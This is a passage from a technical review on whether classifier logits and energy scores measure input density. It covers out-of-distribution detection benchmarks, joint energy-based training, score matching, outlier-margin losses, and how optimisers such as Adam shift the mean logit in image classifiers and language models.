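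The CIFAR-10 averages combine very different results on the individual OOD sets. GEM had a lower FPR95 than the energy score on close-up textures (15.06% against 52.79%) and house numbers (13.42% against 35.59%). The energy score was better on the other four sets, which mostly show scenes. On Places365, for example, its FPR95 was 40.14%, against 68.03% for GEM.

If the energy score worked because it followed the density, a score designed to follow a density more closely should have beaten it on every test set. GEM beat it on some sets and did much worse on others. This may be because the features are not Gaussian, or because something other than their density separates the scenes from the CIFAR-10 classes. In either case, a good detection result is weak evidence that a score follows a density, whether the score is GEM or energy.

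Peng and colleagues also compared the two scores on other networks, again with mixed results. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, energy had the lower FPR95 (26.55% against 29.56% for GEM), and this time it also had the better AUROC. With CIFAR-100, GEM had the lower FPR95 (49.31% against 68.45%). On a network trained on ImageNet, GEM had the lower FPR95 (59.39% against 62.39%) but also the lower AUROC (80.25% against 84.91%).

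### Feature density is not input density

Even a perfect GEM score would give the density of the feature vector, not of the input. Suppose each input in the example had a second coordinate that was always close to 0 in the training data, and the network ignored it. The inputs (2, 0) and (2, 1000) would then have the same feature vector and GEM score, although the training data contain nothing like (2, 1000).

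*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows the same effect in a trained network. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and used it to detect photographs of dogs. The dogs' feature vectors overlapped heavily with the cats', since training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs. The nearest Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

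A better density estimate would not separate inputs whose features coincide. Li and colleagues tested how separable the features are by training a linear classifier to distinguish the features of ImageNet photographs from those of OOD images. Even with training examples of both, which no ordinary detector has, the classifier could not cleanly separate the harder OOD sets. They also found that feature directions irrelevant to a given OOD set cause errors. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one OOD set made detection worse on others, and the useful directions cannot be identified from the density of the in-distribution features.

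### Later feature-density scores

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) keeps the Gaussian approach but changes the features it is applied to. Müller and Hein tested detectors on 44 ImageNet classifiers with five OOD sets. The average FPR95 was 53.0% for the energy score, 42.5% for the nearest Mahalanobis distance and 56.3% for a Gaussian mixture. Dividing each feature vector by its length before fitting the Gaussians lowered the Mahalanobis figure to 34.9%, the best average in the comparison, and improved detection on 41 of the 44 networks.

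Müller and Hein attribute the gain to a failure of the Gaussian assumption. If features followed the fitted Gaussians, their norms would vary little, but in several networks they varied far more, both within and between classes. Inputs with a large feature norm then got a high OOD score whether or not they were in-distribution, while inputs with a small norm passed as in-distribution, even images of a single flat colour.

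A poor Gaussian fit is not the whole explanation. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) uses a normalising flow, a neural network that learns a density without assuming that it is Gaussian. Dividing the features by their length, or norm, also greatly improved this score on OOD images very unlike the familiar data. The paper explains that a perfect picture of a cat can have an unusually large feature norm, so a density estimate may flag it as OOD. The estimate would be correct, since such a picture is rare, but a detector of unknown classes should accept it. Removing the norm helps because the flow then estimates the density of a different quantity.

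How much of the norm to remove seems to depend on the network. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) divide each feature vector by its length raised to a power β, so β = 0 leaves the features unchanged and β = 1 gives them all length 1. The best β differed between networks and datasets, and Janiak and colleagues propose a way to choose it from familiar data alone. More broadly, they find that Mahalanobis scores are not universally reliable and can change sharply with the pre-training data and with fine-tuning.

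*MM++* (2026) combines length-normalised features from several layers in one Mahalanobis score. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for networks that predict material properties, includes Gaussian mixtures, kernel density estimates and normalising flows among its detectors.

There is less agreement on how well feature scores carry over between types of network. *CORE* (2026) reports that feature scores vary more in performance between convolutional networks and transformers, the two main designs for image classifiers, than any other kind of score, and that scores computed from logits are the most consistent. Müller and Hein's results seem to conflict with this. Across the 44 networks, the FPR95 of the energy score, which is computed from logits, ranged from 22.6% to 95.9%, while that of the length-normalised Mahalanobis score, a feature score, ranged from 17.7% to 52.5%.

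## Training terms that fix the energy, and what they fix it to

GEM and similar methods leave the classifier unchanged and fit a density to its features afterwards. The alternative is to add a term to the training loss so that the loss determines L(x). Researchers have tried several such terms, but only some relate L(x) to the density.

### The missing force

On the joint reading, log p(x) = L(x) − log Z. Fitting this density to data by maximum likelihood means changing the weights so that log p(x) rises on the training inputs. Both L(x) and Z depend on the weights, and the gradient is

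gradient of log p(x) = gradient of L(x) − average gradient of L(x′), with x′ drawn from the network's own density

The subtracted part comes from log Z. Since Z is the integral of exp(L), each input contributes to the gradient of log Z in proportion to exp(L), and therefore to its density under the network. A training step therefore raises L on a training input and lowers it on inputs sampled from the network. The two effects cancel on average when the network's density equals the data's density.

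Cross-entropy has no subtracted part because it compares only the logits of a single input. Sustek and colleagues write that standard training estimates the class probabilities well, while p(x) is "not being optimized at all".

In the example with two bell curves, the likelihood term determines w, the weight on x² in both logits, which the labels left free. The likelihood gradient for w is the average of x² over the data, which is 5, minus the average of x² over the network's density.

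- At w = −1/4, the network's density consists of bell curves centred on ±4 with variance 2. The average of x² is 18 and the gradient is −13, so w falls.
- At w = −1, the bell curves are centred on ±1 and have variance 1/2. The average is 1.5 and the gradient is +3.5, so w rises.
- At w = −1/2, the network's density is the true one. Both averages are 5 and w stays put.

If w is 0 or more, Z is infinite on the real line and there is no density to fit.

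### Joint training

Grathwohl and colleagues train a joint energy-based model (JEM) to maximize log p(y|x) + log p(x), which equals log p(x,y). The first term is the negative of the cross-entropy loss. With a flexible enough network, unlimited data and exact gradients, the optimum has the correct class probabilities, and its L(x) equals the log-density plus a constant.

The difficulty is drawing inputs from the network's density. JEM does it approximately, with a method called Langevin sampling:

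1. Take an image from a store of 10,000 earlier samples or, 5% of the time, start from random noise.
2. Adjust the pixels 20 times in the direction that raises L, adding a little random noise each time.
3. Update the weights to reduce cross-entropy, raise L on a training image and lower L on the sampled image.
4. Return the sampled image to the store.

The paper's pseudocode gives the difference in step 3 the wrong sign, so minimising it would lower L on the data. The paper's gradient formula has the correct sign.

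Proper Langevin sampling ties the amount of noise to the step size. For JEM's steps, the noise should have a standard deviation of about 1.4, on pixels scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Grathwohl and colleagues used 0.01 and acknowledge that this is no longer a valid sampler. With so little noise, the sampler mostly moves images towards nearby peaks of L. The guarantee about the optimum therefore doesn't fully carry over to the networks they trained, and L may partly reflect the sampling procedure. They noticed that recently started samples almost always looked like frogs and old ones like cars. Cars also had the highest log p(x) of the ten classes. This ranking could be correct, because classes of equal size can differ in density if the pictures in one vary less, but the sampler may have contributed to it.

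JEM reached 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 95.8% for an ordinary network of the same type. Most of this gap arose because Grathwohl and colleagues removed batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales activations. Removing it raised the error from 4.2% to 6.4%, which leaves 0.7 percentage points for the likelihood term. On CIFAR-100, networks of identical architecture reached 72.2% accuracy with the likelihood term and 74.2% without it.

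The larger drawbacks are computing time and instability. Each of the 20 sampling steps takes about as much computation as a whole step of ordinary training. Runs also regularly diverged. Occasionally an image from the store had far higher energy than the rest, and its gradient, orders of magnitude larger than the others, disrupted the weights. Clipping gradients or energies did not stabilise training without harming the results. Lowering the learning rate, adding sampling steps, or restarting from a saved checkpoint with a different random seed did help. It can also be hard to tell whether training is working, because the likelihood cannot be computed without Z.

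Sustek and colleagues trace the divergence to an imbalance between raising L on training images and lowering it on sampled ones. The sampled images often have energies far from those of the training data, so the two effects no longer cancel out. They rebalance the two contributions and report higher accuracy than the original JEM on both CIFAR sets. Their method even works without sampled images, if one treats the training inputs as the only inputs that exist. But then the density compares training inputs only with each other, and training constrains the energy of a brain scan no more than cross-entropy did.

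Progress since then has been gradual. According to *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026), later methods need less computation and are more stable, but they still depend on either the sampling loop or a second network trained adversarially to generate the samples. Nearly all of this work concerns images. *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation in canonical joint energy-based models* (2026) still cites the instability as the reason to look for other samplers. According to the same paper, the theory behind one promising candidate assumes noise that changes over time, whereas JEM keeps the noise fixed. Abandoning energies does not remove the tension between classification and generation. *Joint Flow Matching* (2026) uses a different kind of model for both and reports 90.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but its generated images are not as good as those from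 specialised generators.

### Score matching

Srinivas and Fleuret found a way to avoid sampling while studying how each pixel affects a logit. They had shown that these effects can be arbitrary, and wanted to know why they look so orderly in ordinary networks. They hypothesized that the logit of a class follows the log-density of that class's images. To test this, they trained some networks to strengthen the relation and others to weaken it.

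They used score matching, which Hyvärinen introduced in 2005. It fits the slope of the log-density, meaning its gradient with respect to the input. The constant log Z drops out. The true slope is unknown, but integration by parts turns the squared error into something one can average over the data. For a single real input, with s(x) as the slope of the modelled log-density, the quantity to minimise is

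average over the data of [s′(x) + s(x)²/2]

The s′ term favours a log-density that curves downwards at the data points, and the squared term keeps its slope there close to zero. Together they make the density fall off around the data. This is a local version of the force that cross-entropy lacks, because it compares each training input only with its immediate surroundings.

In the Gaussian example, the logit for the right-hand class is wx² + 2x − 2, and its slope is 2wx + 2. The score-matching loss, which is half the squared slope plus the slope's derivative, averages 10w² + 10w + 2 over that class. This average is smallest at w = −1/2, the value that gives the right density.

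For images, s′ becomes a sum of second derivatives over all the pixels, which takes a lot of computation. Srinivas and Fleuret approximate the sum by adding slight noise to an image and measuring how much the class logit changes on average. They also penalise very large values of the sum, because a network could otherwise improve the training objective without limit by placing a spike of density on each training image.

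One experiment compared four versions of an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-100. The first used labels alone, and the second added score matching. The third, "anti-score-matching", pushed the sum of second derivatives up instead of down. The fourth penalized the size of the logit's gradient, without the second-derivative term.

They first added random noise to images and computed the factor by which the class's implied density changed. In the ordinary network, the noisy images had a higher density than the real ones. Anti-score-matching made this worse, while score matching and the gradient penalty improved it.

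They then started from random inputs and adjusted the pixels to raise the logit of a chosen class. The GAN-test score is the percentage of the resulting images that a separately trained classifier assigns to the chosen class.

| Training on CIFAR-100 | Accuracy (%) | GAN-test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 78.01 | 59.47 |
| With anti-score-matching | 74.87 | 16.40 |
| With score matching | 72.20 | 72.75 |
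| With gradient-norm penalty | 76.60 | 80.07 |

None of the generated images looked realistic. The gradient penalty had the best GAN-test score although it does not fit a density, so the GAN-test is at most an indirect measure of density. It gives higher scores to images with features that another classifier recognises.

Srinivas and Fleuret conjecture that ordinary training accidentally brings the implied densities partly into line with the data, perhaps because stochastic gradient descent, the usual optimiser, favours small gradients. The baseline GAN-test score is consistent with this, since it is above the roughly 1% expected by chance with 100 classes, but the noise test fits poorly because real photographs with random noise added are far rarer than clean ones. A logit that responds to learned features without following a density could produce both results.

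Both tests use class logits, not L. But when the network classifies an image with near certainty, L is almost equal to the top logit, so if noise raises that logit, L must rise by nearly as much or more. The published curves are averages over the whole dataset, so they do not show how many images this happens for.

Even a perfect optimum would determine less than JEM's, because slopes fix the log-density only up to a separate constant in each connected region of data. If photographs of cats and photographs of horses form separate regions, with no intermediate pictures between them, L could be 10 too high on every cat and correct on every horse. Cross-entropy cannot determine this offset between the two regions.

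### Energy margins and outlier images

Besides the score for ready-made classifiers, Liu and colleagues proposed a way to train the energy directly. It needs a collection of outlier images to stand in for OOD inputs. They took 80 Million Tiny Images, a large set of small pictures from the web, and removed everything that also appears in the CIFAR sets. The loss is cross-entropy plus a multiple of

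average over training data of max(0, E(x) − m_in)² + average over outliers of max(0, m_out − E(x))²

The first average penalises training images with energy above the margin m_in. The second penalises outliers with energy below m_out, so this loss does raise energy away from the training data.

The loss creates a gap only if m_in is lower than m_out. In the main text the ranges appear to be swapped, with m_in chosen from −3, −5 and −7 and m_out from −15 to −27. With m_in = −3 and m_out = −23, a network that gave every image an energy of −10 would incur no penalty. The appendix gives plausible values, with a best m_in of −23 for CIFAR-10 and −27 for CIFAR-100, and a best m_out of −5 for both.

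*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* derives the energy that minimises this loss. Cross-entropy does not constrain the energy, so one can minimise the margin terms separately at each input. Let r be the probability that x came from the training data rather than the outliers, when both are equally likely beforehand:

r = p_in(x) / (p_in(x) + p_out(x))

Between the margins, the expected penalty at x is proportional to

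r(E − m_in)² + (1 − r)(m_out − E)²

Setting the derivative with respect to E to zero gives r(E − m_in) = (1 − r)(m_out − E), and therefore

E(x) = r·m_in + (1 − r)·m_out, or −E(x) = r(m_out − m_in) − m_out

The best energy is a weighted average of the two margins. It depends on the density of the training data only through its ratio to the density of the outliers. If both densities are a thousand times lower at one image than at another, the two images get the same energy.

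The choice of outliers can reverse the result. We can see this by using the two bell curves as training data, with margins of −23 and −5, and comparing outliers spread evenly between −10 and 10 with outliers from a standard normal distribution.

| x | Density of training data | E(x), uniform outliers | E(x), normal outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.054 | −14.3 | −7.1 |
| 2 | 0.200 | −19.4 | −19.2 |
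| 6 | 0.00007 | −5.0 | −23.0 |

With uniform outliers, the energy ranks the three points by density. With normal outliers, x = 6 is the most "familiar" point because the outliers are even rarer there than the data. It was also the most familiar point for the linear logits trained on labels alone. The outlier density acts as the base measure g, so in margin training the experimenter chooses g by choosing the outliers.

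The same paper proves that ranking inputs by density is equivalent to ranking them by the output of an ideal discriminator between the data and uniform noise, which makes uniform outliers a natural choice for anyone who wants a density. For images, however, this discriminator is too easy to train. Uniform noise almost never resembles a photograph, so training does not constrain the output for other photographs. A network trained to tell CIFAR-10 from uniform noise separated the two perfectly, yet its average AUROC on seven other OOD sets was 45.9%, slightly worse than chance.

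Liu and colleagues got much better detection with web images as outliers. Average FPR95 fell from 33.01% to 3.32% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.60% to 47.55% on CIFAR-100. Classification error hardly changed, as one would expect if the margin terms change only what cross-entropy leaves undetermined.

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* repeats the experiment with outliers from OpenImages, a photo collection, and reports more mixed results. Accuracy fell from 95.16% to 94.13% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.16% to 73.47% on CIFAR-100, so the two objectives can interfere when they share a network's weights. For the CIFAR-10 network, FPR95 was 1.44% on new OpenImages pictures but 65.60% on CIFAR-100 pictures, worse than the 60.43% from an ordinary network's top softmax probability. There was also no gain on 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection that supplied both CIFAR sets (53.98% against 53.44%).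 This would be expected if the energy follows the ratio of the training data's density to the outliers' density, since pictures from the same collection as CIFAR-10 may look as unlike OpenImages as CIFAR-10 itself does.

### An extra logit

The freedom in the logits also disappears if one adds a further class whose logit is always 0. Softmax then runs over K + 1 classes, and the probability of the extra class is

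1 / (1 + exp(L(x)))

Adding the same constant to all K original logits now changes the probabilities. For the cat picture with logits 5, 1 and 0, the extra class has a probability of 0.007. Subtracting 4 from the three logits raises that probability to 0.26 and the loss from 0.03 to 0.33.

The extra logit alone does not fix L. If every training example belongs to one of the original classes, the loss keeps falling as L rises, so no finite L minimizes it. The extra logit does lower the energy of the training data, an effect Liu and colleagues attributed to cross-entropy, but nothing yet raises the energy of other inputs.

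Outliers labelled as the extra class supply that force. At the optimum the probability of the extra class is the true probability that x is an outlier, and solving for L gives

L(x) = log p_in(x) − log p_out(x) + constant

The constant depends only on the proportion of outliers in training. L is again a comparison with the outliers, but here it is the logarithm of the density ratio itself and is not confined between two margins. With uniform outliers, it would be the log-density. This way of estimating a density is called noise-contrastive estimation. Grathwohl and colleagues mention it as an alternative to sampling that is hard to extend to high-dimensional data.

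Most networks with a "background" class learn the extra logit like the others. Adding the same number to all K + 1 logits changes no probability, so L(x), the log-sum-exp of the original K logits, is again undetermined. Training determines only the difference between L(x) and the extra logit. A detector should use that difference, or equivalently the probability of the background class.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Energy-Based Open-World Uncertainty Modeling for Confidence Calibration*, also use a softmax over K + 1 outputs, to make a classifier's confidence scores more reliable. They add a new energy-based objective and report a proof that optimising it forces the extra output to capture the distribution of the inputs. Their claim is compatible with the invariance argument because it depends on the new objective and concerns the extra output.

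The table lists what each kind of training identifies at a perfect optimum, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network. It omits penalties that hold L near one constant, which fix the energy to nearly the same value for every input.

| Training | Extra data or sampling | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | None | Class probabilities; L(x) stays free at every input |
| Cross-entropy and log p(x) (JEM) | Samples from the network's own density | L(x) = log-density, up to one constant |
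| Cross-entropy and score matching on class logits | Slightly noisy copies of training images | Slopes of each class's log-density; L(x) = log-density, up to one constant per connected region |
| Cross-entropy and energy margins | Outlier images | L(x) = a rescaled probability that x is training data and not an outlier |
| Extra logit fixed at 0 | Outlier images | L(x) = log of the density ratio between training data and outliers, up to one constant |
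| Extra logit learned | Outlier images | The same log-ratio, but as L(x) minus the extra logit; L(x) alone stays free |

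## Where training leaves the mean logit

Most classifiers train on cross-entropy alone and still end up with an energy function. Cross-entropy leaves one number free at every input. The mean logit m(x), the average of the K logits, is a convenient choice for that number because we can track it through each training step.

### An exact split of the log-sum-exp

L(x) is the sum of m(x) and the average over the classes of −log p_k(x). Relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence or KL, splits this average further. It measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Let u be the uniform distribution, which gives every class the probability 1/K. Its relative entropy to the softmax probabilities is

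KL(u‖p(x)) = Σ (1/K) · log((1/K) / p_k(x))

This is zero if all classes are equally probable and positive otherwise. Writing out the logarithm gives −log K plus the average of −log p_k(x), so

L(x) = m(x) + log K + KL(u‖p(x))

The split is exact for any logits. Since log K is the same for every input and the KL term depends only on the softmax probabilities, m(x) is the only term that can change while the probabilities stay fixed. For the two pictures used earlier, the terms before and after the per-input shifts are as follows (rounded to two decimals).

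| Picture | m(x) | log K | KL(u‖p(x)) | L(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, original | 2 | 1.10 | 1.93 | 5.02 |
| B, original | 1 | 1.10 | 0.31 | 2.41 |
| A, shifted by −4 | −2 | 1.10 | 1.93 | 1.02 |
| B, shifted by +1 | 2 | 1.10 | 0.31 | 3.41 |

If we centre each picture's logits by subtracting their mean, the original and shifted networks again give the same values of L, 3.02 for A and 1.41 for B.

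The split also tells us what the mean logit would have to be for L to follow a density q:

m(x) = log q(x) − KL(u‖p(x)) + constant

For the energy to give a density, the mean logit would have to be higher at common inputs and, among equally common inputs, lower where the network is more certain of the class. In the example with two bell curves, the logits that gave the right density have a mean of −x²/2 − 2.

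### The average weight vector

Most classifiers compute their logits in a linear last layer, f_k(x) = w_k·h(x) + b_k, with a weight vector w_k and a bias b_k for each class. Averaging over the classes gives

m(x) = w̄·h(x) + b̄

where w̄ is the average weight vector and b̄ the average bias. Since b̄ is the same for every input, it is harmless. Once the features are given, everything in the mean logit that can differ between inputs comes from the single vector w̄. The class weights (2.5, 2), (0.5, 1) and (0, 0) from the earlier two-feature example average to (1, 1), which gives mean logits of 2 for picture A and 1 for picture B.

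For one training example, the gradient of the loss with respect to w_k is the gradient with respect to logit k multiplied by h(x). The logit gradients sum to zero, so the K weight gradients also sum to zero, for each example and therefore for every batch. Plain gradient descent subtracts a multiple of these gradients, so it changes the individual weight vectors but leaves their average, w̄, at its random initial value.

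In *Neural Mechanics*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) derive this from a translation symmetry of the loss. Adding the same constant to one feature's weight in every class leaves the loss unchanged. They prove that idealised gradient descent conserves a quantity for each symmetry of this kind, in this case the sum of that feature's weights over the classes. This holds for any dataset, so the conserved value contains no information about how common the training inputs are.

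Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, proves that several other optimisers conserve w̄ exactly, including gradient descent with momentum, which steps along a running average of past gradients, and two newer methods, Shampoo and Muon. As a check, Kar trained a 512-class softmax classifier for 300 steps with these optimisers. w̄ and b̄ changed by at most 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is rounding error.

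This holds only if the last layer is linear and its weights are used nowhere else in the network. The first condition excludes models that apply a nonlinear function to the logits before softmax. Image classifiers meet the second, but many language models use the same matrix to embed input words and to predict output words, and the gradients from its use as an embedding need not sum to zero.

The mean logit can still change because the features change, but the gradient that reaches the features does not depend on w̄ either. Two networks that differ only in their starting w̄ will therefore learn the same features and class probabilities. If the starting weights are Gaussian, w̄ is independent of the differences between the class weights, and w̄ and −w̄ are equally likely. So for every trained network, there is an equally likely network that makes the same predictions but has the opposite w̄·h(x).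 If the mean logit is higher at common inputs in one network, it is lower there in the other.

Given this derivation, gradient descent is unlikely to put the density into the mean logit indirectly. The part of the mean logit that comes from the random starting weights is also small. If those weights have a standard deviation of s and there are K classes, the mean logit at a feature vector of length ‖h‖ has a standard deviation of s‖h‖/√K over random starts. With s = 0.05, ‖h‖ = 10 and K = 100, this standard deviation is 0.05. By comparison, the two CIFAR-100 images in the example of Akhavan Attar and colleagues differed in L by 18.41.

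### Weight decay shrinks it further

Recipes for training image classifiers usually include weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. The gradients add nothing to w̄, so each step multiplies it by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay constant.

At a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0005, each step multiplies w̄ by 0.99995. After 200 passes through the 50,000 CIFAR training images in batches of 128, or 78,200 steps, w̄ has about 2% of its original length. Most recipes lower the learning rate during training, which slows the shrinkage. If the rate falls steadily to zero, about 14% of the length is left. With momentum at the common setting of 0.9 and the decay term inside the running average, w̄ shrinks ten times as fast and practically nothing remains.

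Kunin and colleagues tested the prediction on VGG-16, an image classifier, which they trained for 100 passes through Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs. For each feature, they added up the last layer's weights over all classes, which gives K times the corresponding entry of w̄. The sums followed the predicted exponential curves almost perfectly and fell faster with stronger weight decay. With an unusually high momentum of 0.99, the sums oscillated, as predicted.

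Weight decay constrains the mean logit, which cross-entropy leaves free. The sum of the squared class weights equals the sum of their squared distances from w̄ plus K times the squared length of w̄. Among all last layers that give the same class probabilities on the same features, the penalty on squared weights is therefore smallest for the one with w̄ = 0. The full training objective can thus fix L(x), up to a constant, for given features and class probabilities, but it does so by making the mean logit the same for every input, common or rare.

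Kunin and colleagues measured weights, but the mean logit also depends on the features. Anyone with a trained image classifier can check the remaining step by subtracting each image's mean logit from its logits and recomputing AUROC and FPR95. If the network was trained by gradient descent with the usual weight decay, the derivation predicts that detection will hardly change.

### The energy score at zero mean logit

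Suppose that the mean logit is zero at every input. (Any other constant would only move all energies by the same amount.) The statements in this subsection are derivations from the split, which now reads

L(x) = log K + KL(u‖p(x))

The energy score is then a function of the softmax probabilities, so it contains no information that they lack. It is in fact the average of their logarithms:

E(x) = (log p_1(x) + … + log p_K(x)) / K

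The energy score can still rank inputs differently from the top softmax probability, because it depends on the logarithms of all K probabilities, weighted equally. Take three classes with probabilities 0.99, 0.005 and 0.005. L is 3.54. If the probabilities are 0.99, 0.00999 and 0.00001, L is 5.38. The top probability is the same, but the second input scores as more familiar because one of the other classes has a much lower probability.

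This suggests how energy could beat softmax confidence as a detector without measuring density. A well-trained network gives most familiar images a top probability close to 1, so that probability barely distinguishes them, but the tiny probabilities of the other classes vary by many orders of magnitude. In the CIFAR-100 example, if the network's mean logit was close to zero, the geometric mean of the 100 class probabilities was about 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ for the first image and 8 × 10⁻⁷ for the second. Differences in the other classes' probabilities could therefore account for the whole gap in L.

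At the population optimum, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the softmax probabilities equal the true class probabilities at each input. L depends only on those probabilities, not on how common the input is. If the source of the animal photographs produced night scenes ten times as often, but the probability of each animal given the picture stayed the same, the optimal energies would not change.

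If a picture's label is certain, the true probability of every other class is 0 and the KL term is infinite. No finite logits reach the optimum for such a picture, and its L depends on how long training lasts.

In the single-layer classifier for the two bell curves, for example, the mean logit is −2 at every x, so it does not correct for the scarcity of data at x = 6.

Because relative entropy is never negative, the split also implies that L(x) is at least log K everywhere, so exp(L(x)) is at least K. The integral of exp(L) over an unbounded input space is therefore infinite, and the joint reading gives no density for such a network, however well it classifies.

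Pixels have a limited range, so for images Z is finite and the network does define a density, but it is very unlike the data's. The CIFAR-10 image from the 2020 energy paper has L = 11.19. If the paper's network had a mean logit of zero, no image could have an L below log 10 = 2.30, so no image's density could be more than about 7,200 times lower than this one's. If every recognisable photograph also had L = 11.19, and photographs filled a millionth of the pixel range, they would have less than 1% of the total probability. The rest would lie on images that look like noise. The true fraction is far smaller than a millionth.

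### Adam makes the average drift

Adam, the usual optimiser for language models and for many newer image models, does not conserve w̄. It keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Weights with small gradients therefore take relatively large steps.

For the cat picture with logits 5, 1 and 0, the gradients of the biases are −0.024 for cat, 0.018 for dog and 0.007 for horse, which sum to zero up to rounding. Adam's first step divides each gradient by its own size, so cat's bias rises by the learning rate and the other two fall by the same amount. The average bias therefore falls by a third of the learning rate.

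A language model is also a classifier. Its input is the text so far, and its classes are the tokens (words and pieces of words) that could come next, often about 50,000 of them. The tokens' weight vectors tend to lie together on one side of the origin. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) traced this to the Adam optimiser in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*. They found that Adam's running average of squared gradients is roughly proportional to how often a token occurs, so the weights of rare tokens take larger steps for a given gradient.

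Their modified optimiser, Coupled Adam, uses one shared average of squared gradients for all tokens, which restores the zero sum. They trained models of 125 million parameters on 20 billion tokens with each optimiser. Under ordinary Adam, w̄ was 82% as long as a token's own weight vector on average, compared with 3% under Coupled Adam. The length of w̄ under ordinary Adam also grew with the amount of training, from 1.10 after 5 billion tokens to 2.14 after 20 billion. These models used the same weights for reading and predicting tokens, which may be why the average did not stay exactly at its starting value under Coupled Adam.

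Kar shows that in one step each entry of w̄ drifts by exactly minus the learning rate times the covariance, across the classes, between Adam's scaling factor and its averaged gradient. For the biases, a token that has not occurred for a while typically has a positive averaged gradient and a large scaling factor, so the covariance is positive and the average bias falls.

To measure the drift, Kar trained a small language model for 20,000 steps on sequences from a known random process. The model used separate weights for reading and predicting. The mean logits are averages over 2,048 contexts that the model had not seen.

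| Optimiser | Test cross-entropy | Mean logit |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | 3.467 | 0.00 |
| Coupled Adam | 3.499 | 0.00 |
| Adam with a longer memory for squared gradients | 3.537 | −8.45 |
| Adam with weight decay of 0.1 | 3.558 | −16.04 |
| Adam | 3.603 | −46.83 |

Weight decay reduced the drift but did not stop it. The test loss in this table rises with the drift, but adding the same amount to every class's logit cannot change the predictions. Kar describes a separate effect in which training with Adam can leave rare tokens with too little probability, but the experiment does not show how much of the extra loss comes from this effect.

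The direction of the drift also counts against the density reading. The mean logit became strongly negative on text from the same source as the training data. To the extent that this comes from w̄ rather than the biases, an input that activates the features only weakly would have a mean logit closer to zero, so the drift would raise its L relative to that of familiar inputs.

How far this applies to image classifiers probably depends on the number of classes. With ten equally common classes and batches of 128 images, nearly every class appears at every step, so the running averages stay similar across classes. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and batches of 256, about three quarters of the classes are missing from any one step. Kar proves a related result for sign descent, an extreme version of Adam in which all weights move by the same amount. In a model with only biases, the average bias falls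 in expectation whenever the batch size is less than half the number of classes. An ImageNet model trained with Adam may therefore have a mean logit well away from zero, so the results for a zero mean logit may not hold for it.

### Mean logits in published language models

Kim (2026), in *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers*, measured the mean logit in language models released by others. Kim ran each model on Wikipedia articles, once with its original logits and once after centring them by subtracting w̄ from every token's weights, which sets the mean logit to zero. The table gives the magnitude that the mean logit exceeded in only 1% of contexts before centring. Perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy, was the same before and after centring.

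| Model | Perplexity | Size of mean logit (99th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 42.58 | 263.91 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 29.56 | 273.91 |
| GPT-2 Large | 25.43 | 8.47 |
| Pythia-160M | 41.68 | 756.65 |
| Pythia-410M | 24.81 | 6.80 |
| Pythia-1B | 17.42 | 2.74 |

The Pythia models were trained on the same text, so the data density is the same for all of them. But their mean logits differ by a factor of more than 250.

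A large mean logit would be harmless if it were the same for every context, but in GPT-2 it varies. Kim's averages imply that the typical (root-mean-square) distance between L and the logarithm of the vocabulary size was about 110 with the original logits and about 7 after centring, so the mean logit made up most of that distance. Since the mean logit exceeded 263 in 1% of contexts, it must have differed between contexts by more than 100. If the energy is read as a density, a difference of 100 makes one context about 10⁴³ times as probable as another. Centring removes that difference without changing any prediction.

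Engineers have studied the drift because it can make the computed probabilities inaccurate. A computer stores numbers with limited precision, so it represents the differences between logits less accurately when the logits are large. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) repeats an example with eleven logits, one of 128.5 and ten of 128. The first class should have a probability of 0.142, but it gets 0.091 if 128.5 is rounded to 128.

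They trained models of 16 to 221 million parameters on 13.1 billion tokens, at seven learning rates. Without countermeasures, the mean logit diverged at the higher rates and training failed. One remedy, centring, subtracted w̄ from all token weights after every step. Another added a penalty on the squared length of w̄. They compared methods by how far the test loss exceeded its best value, averaged over the learning rates. For the largest model with separate output weights, this figure was 0.412 without countermeasures, 0.253 with weight decay, 0.061 with centring and 0.056 with the penalty. At learning rates where ordinary training succeeded, centring left the spread of the logits around their mean almost unchanged.

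If the drift matters only because of rounding, higher precision should make it harmless. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) tested this by varying the precision of the last layer in models with 28 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens at a high learning rate. Runs that stored and computed the layer in a 16-bit format failed first, and runs that stored it in 32 bits but computed it in 16 failed later. Runs that used 32 bits throughout remained stable for all five random seeds, although their logits also grew. So networks can accumulate large common shifts without harming their predictions, as expected from the invariance argument. Training the last layer by gradient descent with momentum, which conserves w̄, also prevented the failures in 16-bit runs.

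### Z-loss holds the energy near a constant

Another remedy, z-loss, acts on L directly by adding a small multiple of L(x)² to the cross-entropy, usually with a coefficient of 0.0001. It is named after the softmax normaliser Z(x). The 2016 paper *The Z-loss* is about a different loss function. According to Kim, Google's language model PaLM used z-loss to keep training stable, and Stollenwerk and colleagues list several recent models that do the same.

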